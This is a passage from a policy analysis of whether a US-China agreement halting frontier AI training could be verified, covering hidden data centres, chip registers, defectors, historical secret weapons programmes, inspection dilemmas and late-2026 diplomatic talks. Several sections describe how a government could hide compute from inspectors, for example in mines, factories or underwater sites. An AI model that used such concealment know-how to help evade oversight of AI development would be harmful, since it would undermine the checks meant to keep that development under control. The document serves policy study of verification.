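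Once an underwater site was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. Listening devices would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, which generally means inside the state's territorial waters. The best chance to detect the project would be during construction, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables it would need. Teague and colleagues think a violator would find it much easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where lorries and workers attract no attention.

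### What a hidden site could train

Large training runs typically achieve about 40% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A site with N chips therefore needs 10^24 / (N × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 / N seconds to reach the Strict Threshold. Scher and colleagues' calculation assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic, so each chip in it is two and a half times as fast.

| H100-equivalents | Electricity | Chance of detection from above without concealment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in a year |
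|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost none | 290 days | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Low | 29 days | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | High | 3 days | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Very high | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10^27 |

A government could break the Strict Threshold in under ten months with one shipping container of computers, which no analyst would identify from above. Enforcement therefore depends on counting chips rather than spotting buildings. If 100 chips are missing from the register, the only likely signs are a mismatch between sales records and the inventory or a report from someone who knows about them. If a state falsifies its records, the count is uncertain by hundreds of thousands of chips, so a violation this small would almost certainly succeed.

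Such a violation would not be dangerous by itself. If a dangerous system needed 10^26 FLOP, 100 chips would take 79 years to train it. A site with 10,000 chips would take 290 days, and sites begin to be detectable from above at about that size. By Kaplan's figures, a site that size could also match the training of most of Anthropic's 2026 models, not counting experiments.

Satellites currently give some protection against the sites that matter most, but only if the builders are careless. Methods that need less compute would remove that protection. If compute needs kept falling threefold a year, the same system would need only about 1,100 chips two years later, drawing about 1.1 megawatts.

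### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project published its own analysis of secret projects in July 2026 as a supplement to Plan A.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how the scenario's investigators look for the missing chips. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, has accounted for its holdings. Investigators cannot trace about 1% of the chips sold to a final location. They later use satellite images to find data centres that hold half of these chips, and the two governments offer cash and legal amnesty for the rest.

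If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the total, the remaining 0.5% is about 1.4 million. Cash and amnesty might persuade smugglers and their customers to come forward, but would not persuade a government that was hiding the chips itself.

In the scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million at the start of 2029, and half of them are used for AI research and development, so researchers working legally have 200 times as much computing power as the secret project. The forecasters treat computing power as a main driver of progress, so they expect the secret project to advance slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that it would need more than a decade to give China a decisive strategic advantage. They also considered a Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, which could supply power, cooling water and an excuse for digging. They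 concluded that it would probably fail.

The forecasters disagreed among themselves about secret projects while writing the scenario, and they remain very uncertain about this analysis. By 2040 in the scenario, governments are very confident that no secret project exists, but their confidence relies on lie detectors and private methods of monitoring AI that are much better than today's. The forecasters think other countries would very likely detect a project of this size even without those tools, but they are less sure of that. The result also depends on how many new methods leak to the secret project, which is one reason Plan A favours adding computing power over improving algorithms.

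The estimate of more than a decade for Plan A does not apply to MIRI's agreement. In Plan A, legal developers keep advancing, so a secret project has to overtake rivals with far more chips. MIRI's agreement would halt those developers, so a secret project would have nobody to catch up with. With 500,000 H100-equivalents, it could perform 10^26 operations in six days. In MIRI's favour, the agreement would also stop researchers from publishing methods that the project could copy, and starting it earlier would leave fewer chips to hide. Nobody has modelled the net effect of these differences.

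In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one reader proposed placing Chinese officials in American AI laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, while keeping advanced research secret from the public. Another replied that if a laboratory then found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and each could use it in secret. MIRI's resident auditors would create a similar risk, since they would have to understand the forbidden methods they check for.

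### How long earlier programmes stayed hidden

Several governments have run large secret weapons programmes while party to treaties meant to prevent them. The table shows how many years passed before outsiders had convincing evidence, which often came well after the first suspicions.

| Programme | Period hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975–1989, about 14 years under the treaty | A senior scientist who defected |
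| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982–1991, 9 years | Defeat in war, a defector and intrusive inspections |
| Iranian enrichment, including Natanz | About 1985–2002, 17 years (about 2 for the Natanz site) | An exile opposition group, then inspections |
| Iran's Fordow plant | About 2006–2009, 3 years | Western intelligence agencies |

The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the official records of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. It still built up a huge weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but Moscow blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that believable. The West got its first detailed inside account in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director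 of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The convention had no inspectors, so intelligence agencies had to work alone and could establish little. MIRI's scheme would give them much more help.

Before the Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's main nuclear research centre about twice a year. Inspectors saw only what Iraq had declared, while scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings at the same complex. The scientists enriched uranium partly with a method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and that few Western analysts were looking for. When the air war began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear targets on their list. After the war, inspectors with far greater powers found more than twenty nuclear sites.

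Iran's sites came to light more quickly. An exile group revealed Natanz in August 2002, roughly two years after construction began, and the American, British and French leaders announced the existence of Fordow in September 2009. Western agencies had already been watching Fordow for some time, even though Iran had built it inside a mountain. Neither plant had started enriching uranium when it became public. Iran is the most encouraging precedent for MIRI, but those plants took years to build and equip. A government could put 10,000 chips into an existing factory much faster and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP ten months after switching them on.

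Nuclear inspectors can also wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. In 2003, they found particles of enriched uranium this way at an Iranian workshop, even though it had been extensively renovated. AI chips leave no such residue in a room once they are removed. Inspectors might notice heavy cables and cooling pipes, but those could have served many other purposes.

Intelligence agencies can also report a weapons programme that does not exist. In October 2002, American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Some of the evidence came from an Iraqi exile, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ laboratories. United Nations inspectors carried out hundreds of inspections and found no active programme, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded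 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

A similar false alarm could occur under a treaty that relies on informers and on gaps in chip records to detect secret projects. An honest government might be unable to account for 20,000 chips that smugglers had resold, and it would have no way to prove that they weren't in a secret laboratory.

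### Do hidden chips wear out?

MIRI's drafters don't expect to find every hidden chip. They argue that the number of hidden chips would shrink, that some of the people involved would talk, and that governments would use force against a project they discovered.

Scher expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as they break, though he knows of no good estimate of how long that takes. Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate of fairly new chips. If each of the run's 419 interruptions had destroyed one chip, Meta would have been losing about 17% of its chips a year. At that rate, a hidden stock would halve in a little under four years. This overstates the losses, because many of the faults were in cables, software or other parts.

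Better methods could make up for the chips lost to wear. A stock that shrinks by 17% a year keeps its effective power if methods improve by about 21% a year, because 0.83 × 1.21 is roughly 1. If methods improved by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes they would under the agreement, the stock's effective power would grow by about a quarter each year. If the research ban held progress to 12%, it would fall by about 7% a year. Wear therefore helps inspectors only if the restrictions on research work very well.

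Chips may also last longer than this. Teague and colleagues describe an underwater capsule that Microsoft filled with dry nitrogen and left on the seabed for two years. Fewer than 1% of its 864 servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Those servers had no AI chips, which run hotter, but a state could use similar methods to preserve its chips. It could also leave most of them switched off until its researchers were ready. Old chips probably fail more often, so this reply becomes much stronger over several decades, but it gives little reassurance about the first five or ten years.

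### Would the staff talk?

Human sources exposed the Soviet programme and Natanz, and they would probably be the best source on a secret AI project too. A government would need engineers to build the site, technicians to keep it running and researchers to design the model. All of these workers would know that other countries considered the project a threat to everyone, including the workers' own families. The US or Chinese government could offer informants money and a new home.

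The chance of a leak depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If each of n people independently has a probability p of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one informs within T years is 1 − (1 − p)^(nT). If p is 1%, a one-year project has a 63% chance of a leak with 100 people and an 18% chance with 20.

The Soviet case suggests that 1% may be far too high for a police state. If the programme employed 30,000 people and produced one decisive defector in 14 years, the rate was one such defector per 420,000 person-years. At that rate, a site with 500 staff would face about a 0.1% chance of exposure each year. The comparison is crude, because most employees knew little about the whole programme and could not travel abroad. Some may also have leaked information that never became public. AI researchers have many more foreign contacts, and officials would find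 it harder to justify the work to people who had accepted the reasons for the ban.

Still, the history gives no reason to expect an informer within months. Whistleblowers are much better protection against a project that needs thousands of people for a decade than against one that needs a few dozen for a year. If AI systems took over more of the research, a secret project would need even fewer people.

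### Would detection lead to force?

Scher argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would demand proof of compliance, spend billions of dollars on better checks if the existing ones were inadequate, and destroy the suspect computers as a last resort. A government that expected this would have much less to gain from cheating. Its leaders might also share the fear, in which case they would not want the project at all.

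Countries have not consistently used force against nuclear programmes they knew about. Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in September 2007, within months of obtaining photographs from inside it. A computer worm wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, but large-scale air strikes on Natanz and a second plant, Fordow, came only in June 2025, 23 years after Natanz was exposed and 16 years after Fordow was. North Korea's nuclear programme was well known before its first bomb test in 2006, but no one attacked it.

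None of those countries had nuclear weapons when other governments were deciding whether to strike. The United States and China both have them, so an attack on a data centre in either country would risk nuclear war. The attackers would also have to be sure of the location and strike within about ten months, the time a site with 10,000 chips would need to perform 10^26 FLOP. Destroying the building would not eliminate the finished model if the operators had already copied it elsewhere.

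Scher answers that a threat to all human life would change how leaders weigh these risks. That may well be right, and nuclear diplomacy can't settle the question, because nobody expected a few extra centrifuges in Iran to kill everyone. But this answer depends on the other side detecting the project in time. The threat of force is much less likely to discourage a government that has good reason to think it won't be caught.

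Leaders would also have to guess how far a suspected project had progressed. Some people have suggested to MIRI that the treaty authorities run their own closely supervised project, with about as many chips as a violator might have, to find out what a violator could achieve. Scher is undecided. The project would help governments decide whether to use force, but it would mean doing the research that the agreement is meant to prevent.

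### Countries outside the agreement and criminal groups

A country that refused to sign would not have to declare its chips or admit inspectors. Members would watch it with national technical means, refuse to sell it AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and threaten sanctions or force if it began a dangerous project. These measures could work against large projects, because almost no country outside the present supply chain can make advanced AI chips, and a data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide.

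Astral Codex Ten says that no country apart from the United States and China can do much with AI, so including the others in Plan A isn't strictly necessary. That is too lax for an agreement with MIRI's thresholds, because any government can afford 100 chips and many countries already have thousands. Members would need to bring in the countries that host large data centres before the halt began, or at least find out how many chips those countries had.

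Criminal groups have money and smuggling experience, and one critic of MIRI's plan asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building a superintelligence. Scher replied that member countries would crack down on chip smuggling, that few people have the necessary skills, and that most chips would remain in legal use, so unwanted chips would not flood the market.

The compute requirements also support MIRI's position. A cartel that bought 1,000 H100s for about $25 million would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. With 10,000 chips it would need less than ten months, but it would have to spend about $250 million and hide a 10-megawatt site from governments that were looking for it. It could bribe officials but could not rewrite a country's sales records, and its members would have far more reason than loyal state employees to accept a reward. A cartel could plausibly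 build such a system only if the compute needed fell greatly, and by then a dishonest government would have been able to build the same system for years.

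## Distrust between the United States and China

Inspectors can only use these methods if governments let them. The objection that the United States and China distrust each other too much for MIRI's agreement could mean that the two governments would refuse to admit inspectors, disbelieve their reports, or fail to act on a violation. Better equipment might make governments more willing to admit inspectors, but it would not make them act on a violation.

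### Why rivals refuse inspections

Arms races cost both sides money that they could save by agreeing on limits, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections are the real obstacle because they would also expose a state's military weaknesses to its rival. They find the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove its honesty by letting its rival look wherever it wants. But someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

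Their mathematical model shows how good the inspections must be. Suppose a state works secretly on a banned weapon, and each round of work succeeds with probability λ. If a round fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. G is the value of getting the weapon, measured against the punishment for cheating. S is the value that the deal saves, all of which could go to the state as a reward for complying. Leaving out the cost of the work and the effect of delay, the state complies if

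[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

The left side is the state's expected loss, since it forfeits S if it succeeds, or if it fails and the other side notices. The right side is its expected gain. If λ is 10%, inspectors must detect 11% of failed rounds when the weapon is worth twice as much as the deal, 44% when it is worth five times as much, and 78% when it is worth eight times as much. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner would be enormously valuable, so inspectors would need a very good chance of catching anyone who tried to build one.

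Coe and Vaynman's best example of inspections that revealed too much is Iraq. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors' visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that protected him. Saddam had good reason to fear these visits, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

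Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily count them. They failed to limit air forces, since a factory for civilian aircraft could switch to making bombers. Detecting such a switch would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have exposed how low its military stocks had fallen.

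The largest AI data centres resemble battleships in this respect, and a treaty that limited only them could rely mostly on satellites. MIRI's limits apply to even a few dozen chips, so checking compliance would be much more like checking limits on aircraft, and inspectors would have to go inside buildings.

### Data centres that hold military secrets

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections endanger a state most when the banned activity is small, looks like civilian work and shares a site with other secrets. AI training under MIRI's limits can be small, and it uses the same chips as permitted work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states, which want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of a technology.

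In a commercial data centre, the main secrets are the company's code and models, which privacy-preserving checks could eventually protect. A data centre that serves an intelligence agency may also hold intercepted messages, the names of agents and plans for war. Even a power meter there could reveal a sudden rise in activity, which might warn the other side of a coming operation. Neither government is likely to let the other's officials read code in such a building.

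Foreign inspectors would probably learn more in China that they could not have learned otherwise, because it is the more closed society, but the United States has more valuable models to protect. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI and that verification could leak sensitive information.

The agreement's threat of force makes inspections more dangerous for the country that admits them. The agreement's register would record the location of every covered cluster, and an enemy could use it as a list of targets. The largest data centres are already easy to find, but the register would reveal many smaller sites that foreign intelligence agencies might otherwise have missed.

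One way around the problem is to exempt military sites from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran largely did this. Coe and Vaynman think it was reasonable, because Iran would not have accepted broader inspections and imperfect checks can still support a deal. For AI, however, the exemption would be a large loophole, because a government could put its secret project on a military base.

Governments could instead move all covered clusters out of secret buildings. Militaries and intelligence agencies would run permitted models at separate sites that contained nothing else of interest, and inspectors would check those sites. Inspectors would still want to know that no AI chips remained in the secret buildings. They could limit each building's electricity supply, which would rule out 10,000 chips in most offices, but not 100.

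A neutral organisation could also inspect everything and report only whether each state was complying. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides trust the organisation to report violations and keep out spies, and that the inspectors in Iraq failed to keep spies out. For AI, the organisation would also need experts who understood frontier training but had no ties to either country's government or companies.

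### What earlier treaties allowed

Rivals have accepted foreign inspectors before, but on much narrower terms than MIRI proposes.

| Agreement | Inspections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties (1922–1936) | None | Japan withdrew at the end of 1936 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Visits to declared sites and permanent monitoring at one factory gate in each country | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
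| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997) | Routine visits to declared sites, and challenge inspections anywhere | Still in force, with no challenge inspection so far |
| New START (in force from 2011) | Up to 18 visits a year by each side | Inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and up to eight to other declared sites. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. Neither side could demand to search a place the other had not declared.

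The pandemic interrupted these visits in March 2020, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The inspections had worked for nine years, but a conflict outside the treaty kept them from resuming. A war or crisis over Taiwan could disrupt a treaty on AI in the same way.

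Eighteen visits a year would also be far too few, since inspectors would need 19 to 74 years to visit each of the world's estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts once. MIRI's plan to station inspectors permanently at registered sites has precedents, but none on this scale. The United States and China have largely avoided compulsory nuclear inspections, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them only of countries without nuclear weapons.

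The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to giving inspectors the powers they would need to look for hidden chips. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The inspected state may cover equipment and remove sensitive papers, but it cannot refuse the inspection.

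No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, even when Syria used chemical weapons after joining. A government that requests one has to reveal its suspicions, looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and may face a similar request in return. American law lets the president turn away chemical inspectors on grounds of national security, whatever the convention requires. MIRI's draft is weaker than the convention on challenge inspections, since the United States or China could veto one on its own territory.

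### The two countries' records

American critics say Beijing has broken past promises. In the mid-1990s, after China had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 magnets for enriching uranium to a Pakistani laboratory that was not under international supervision. In 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. By 2018, a senior American intelligence official was accusing China of violating that agreement.

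An accusation in February 2026 is closer to the kind of dispute AI inspectors would face. An American official claimed that China had secretly tested a nuclear device in June 2020. China denied it, and the international network that monitors for nuclear tests had recorded nothing large enough to settle the question. Both countries have signed the test ban treaty, but neither has ratified it, so its provisions for on-site inspection are not in force.

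China has its own reasons to doubt the United States. In 1993, American officials claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After the ship had spent weeks at sea, inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. Washington did not apologise. In 2018, the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that passing inspections would do little to stop a new American president from abandoning an agreement.

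Beijing has also objected to location checks on AI chips, which MIRI's scheme might need. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed requiring AI chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. If China suspects a location check in a chip it bought from an American company, it will want a great deal of proof before accepting one as part of a treaty.

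Trachtenberg (2025) is the most pessimistic, arguing in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order rather than stabilise it, which makes meaningful arms control impossible. This is too pessimistic about inspections, since China has admitted international chemical weapons inspectors hundreds of times. The American complaints mostly concern promises that nobody had the power to check. China's main worry should be that the United States will withdraw. In proposals for the Carnegie Endowment, Acton, McDonald and Vaddi find that the American, Chinese and Russian governments all say they support arms control but disagree profoundly about its purposes and preconditions.

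### Believing the results

MIRI's proposed agreement is designed for countries that trust each other very little. Besides the joint council and its inspections, it supports separate efforts by the United States and China to check compliance themselves, so neither has to take an international official's word for it. It would also take effect in stages, so each government could see whether the other kept its early promises before giving up more.

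Separate checks would help most at registered sites, where American and Chinese inspectors could examine the same chips. If they disagreed about what a strange reading meant, they could repeat the test or switch off the power. They could do neither at a suspected unregistered site that may not exist, and a report that no such site was found would be reassuring only if the search had been thorough.

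Suppose American analysts think there is a 20% chance that China has a secret site, and inspectors then search and find nothing. If the inspectors would find such a site nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would find it half the time, the chance falls to 11%, and if they would find it only one time in ten, it is still 18%. Inspectors are least likely to find the smallest clusters, so honest governments could cooperate fully and still suspect each other of hiding them almost as much as before.

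Evidence of a violation may be hard to share too. Coe and Vaynman cite research on the dilemma a government faces when it catches another cheating and must decide whether to publish the proof. If the proof came from an engineer at a secret site, publishing it could get the engineer killed and end the flow of information. Keeping it secret leaves other countries with no reason to believe the accusation, especially after the false American claims about Iraq.

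A staged start would help governments gain confidence in each other, but it would also give them advance notice of the stricter stages, and a dishonest government could use that time to hide chips.

### Acting on a violation

The council works by consensus, so the country that broke the agreement could block a joint response. The other country would then have to act alone or with its allies. It might impose sanctions, restart its own AI development or attack the site.

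Governments have often been slow to act decisively against treaty violations. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with a missile whose tests had begun in 2008. The two countries argued for five more years before the United States left the treaty. Leaving punished Russia very little, because it freed both countries to build the missiles. Leaving MIRI's agreement would also do little to punish a violator, and it would restart the race that the agreement was supposed to stop.

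Scher distinguishes two ways of discouraging a violation. Deterrence by denial makes a violation unlikely to succeed, for example by keeping chips out of the violator's hands, while deterrence by punishment threatens severe consequences afterwards. Denial is more dependable here because it doesn't require a president to risk war over disputed evidence. But it works only to the extent that inspectors have found the chips, so it still depends on verification.

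### "Verification at gunpoint"

MIRI's main reply is that all these precedents come from governments that were not frightened enough. Scher expects leaders who feared extinction to accept very intrusive checks and to force them on others. He calls this "verification at gunpoint", referring to the seriousness of the situation rather than to armed inspectors. He therefore thinks the useful question is whether the checks would work if adopted, since governments will not adopt them today.

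Nuclear history gives this reply some support. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states' strong belief in the danger of nuclear war led them to accept inspections they might otherwise have rejected as too costly or as an attack on their sovereignty. He quotes John F. Kennedy's warning that mankind must end war or war would end mankind. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

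But the Cuban Missile Crisis was in 1962, and American inspectors did not enter Soviet missile sites until 1988. In between, leaders on both sides feared nuclear war but still refused to admit each other's inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found that worries about what inspectors might learn affected virtually every Cold War negotiation they examined.

The comparison is unfair to MIRI in one respect. Soviet and American leaders thought nuclear weapons made them safer, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. A leader who fully accepted this would not want to cheat. In the model, G would be negative, and even poor inspections would be enough.

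A leader who only half believes that superintelligence would be dangerous may be tempted to cheat on a ban, because the evidence that persuades people of the danger also persuades them that superintelligence would be powerful. Suppose a leader thinks that a secret project would kill everyone with probability p, a loss of L, and would otherwise bring a victory worth V. Cheating looks worthwhile if (1 − p)V is greater than pL, or equivalently if p is less than V/(V + L). If the leader considers extinction nine times as bad as victory is good, cheating looks worthwhile when p is below 10%.

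According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI at about that level. Most people would consider extinction far more than nine times as bad as any victory is good, so a much smaller risk would deter them from cheating. An autocrat who expected to lose power without the project, or a general who expected to lose a war, might not see it that way. Leaders may also trust their own engineers more than the average expert does.

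Scher says that leaders would need to share only a fraction of MIRI's concern. That might well be enough for a government to demand inspections of its rival, but giving up superintelligence itself takes more concern. MIRI also invites support from people who want a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the balance of power. They could help get a treaty signed, but their governments would have less reason to comply when they could cheat in secret.

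Shared fear of extinction would still help a lot. In the earlier example, inspectors had to detect 78% of failed attempts when the prize was worth eight times as much as the deal. If that fear halved the value of the prize and doubled the value of the deal, they would need to detect only 11%. But the size of the effect depends on the private beliefs of a few leaders, which inspectors cannot measure and the next leaders may not share.

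### Reasons to leave

A government that did not want to cheat might still leave the agreement because it thought its rival was cheating. Its response would also depend on how sure its leaders were that any superintelligence would kill everyone. Leaders who were certain of this would see nothing to gain by building one first, so they would try to stop the rival's project instead of racing it. Those who thought the machine might obey whoever built it would have a reason to race, because they would be afraid of coming second.

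Most arms control treaties let members withdraw. Finke examined earlier security and environmental agreements. They usually explained how one state could leave, but none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends allowing withdrawal from an AI agreement in extraordinary circumstances. Without that option, states might refuse to join, or might join and later break the rules.

Finke suggests four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. That is short enough for members to respond if, for example, a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. The notice period suits MIRI's agreement less well, because the members' data centres would already exist. A country with a million registered H100s could perform 10^26 operations within three days of regaining control of them. The four months would mostly give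 the other side time to negotiate, prepare its own chips or consider an attack.

China would have particular reason to fear the agreement's collapse, because the United States could restart with perhaps six times as much computing power as China, by estimates for the end of 2025. The United States would give up a lead that Finke puts at about seven months, and the halt would give Chinese companies time to improve their chips within the agreement's limits. Either government could come to believe that waiting favoured the other.

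### Official talks in late 2026

American and Chinese officials have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about a halt. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that when Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

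The American name for these talks doesn't mean that the two governments are discussing superintelligence in MIRI's sense. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government on an "AI Dialogue". Donald Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence", so the White House uses it for the technology in general.

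In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The talks include no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

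Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for cooperation against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It does not mention inspections or limits on training. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Such an agreement would be very hard to verify, since an outsider can't tell whether an officer or a machine approved a strike.

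AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The leaders also don't seem to share the fear on which MIRI's reply depends. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has been more cautious, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

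Some American executives now want to slow down. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The main headings of his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), cover principles for AI legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic. Legislation and voluntary steps can restrain American companies, but China would need its own evidence that the companies were complying. Inspectors from rival governments would have to provide it, or the companies would have to publish far more than they do now.

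### Political will and technical limits

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* observes that two rivals must be open to a deal in principle before asking how to enforce it makes sense. By that standard, the immediate obstacle to MIRI's agreement is political, since the US and Chinese governments could order inspections of their countries' largest commercial data centres next year if they wanted to.

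Even if the United States and China both fully supported a halt, they would still have trouble finding a few hundred chips in a warehouse, or a researcher with a new idea. More money and broader search powers would improve their chances, but past some point the two governments would have to search ordinary factories, offices and homes across both countries.

Technical and political problems affect each other most where secrets are at stake. A government may reject inspectors who need to read its code but accept a sealed device that reports only whether a training run took place. Negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty solved this problem in a similar way. The Americans first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The final treaty used narrower inspections and a sensor that recognised banned missiles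 without revealing the design of others. The sensor made the treaty easier for politicians to accept, though Soviet leaders also had to decide that their generals were exaggerating the danger.

The same could happen with AI, but somebody has to pay for the devices before a treaty exists, and governments that don't expect one have little reason to. The US–China dialogue could start with an inexpensive joint trial. Each country could offer one commercial data centre, where the other's engineers would try to detect a hidden training run. Neither would have to reveal military secrets or agree to a halt, and both would learn how much access their inspectors needed.
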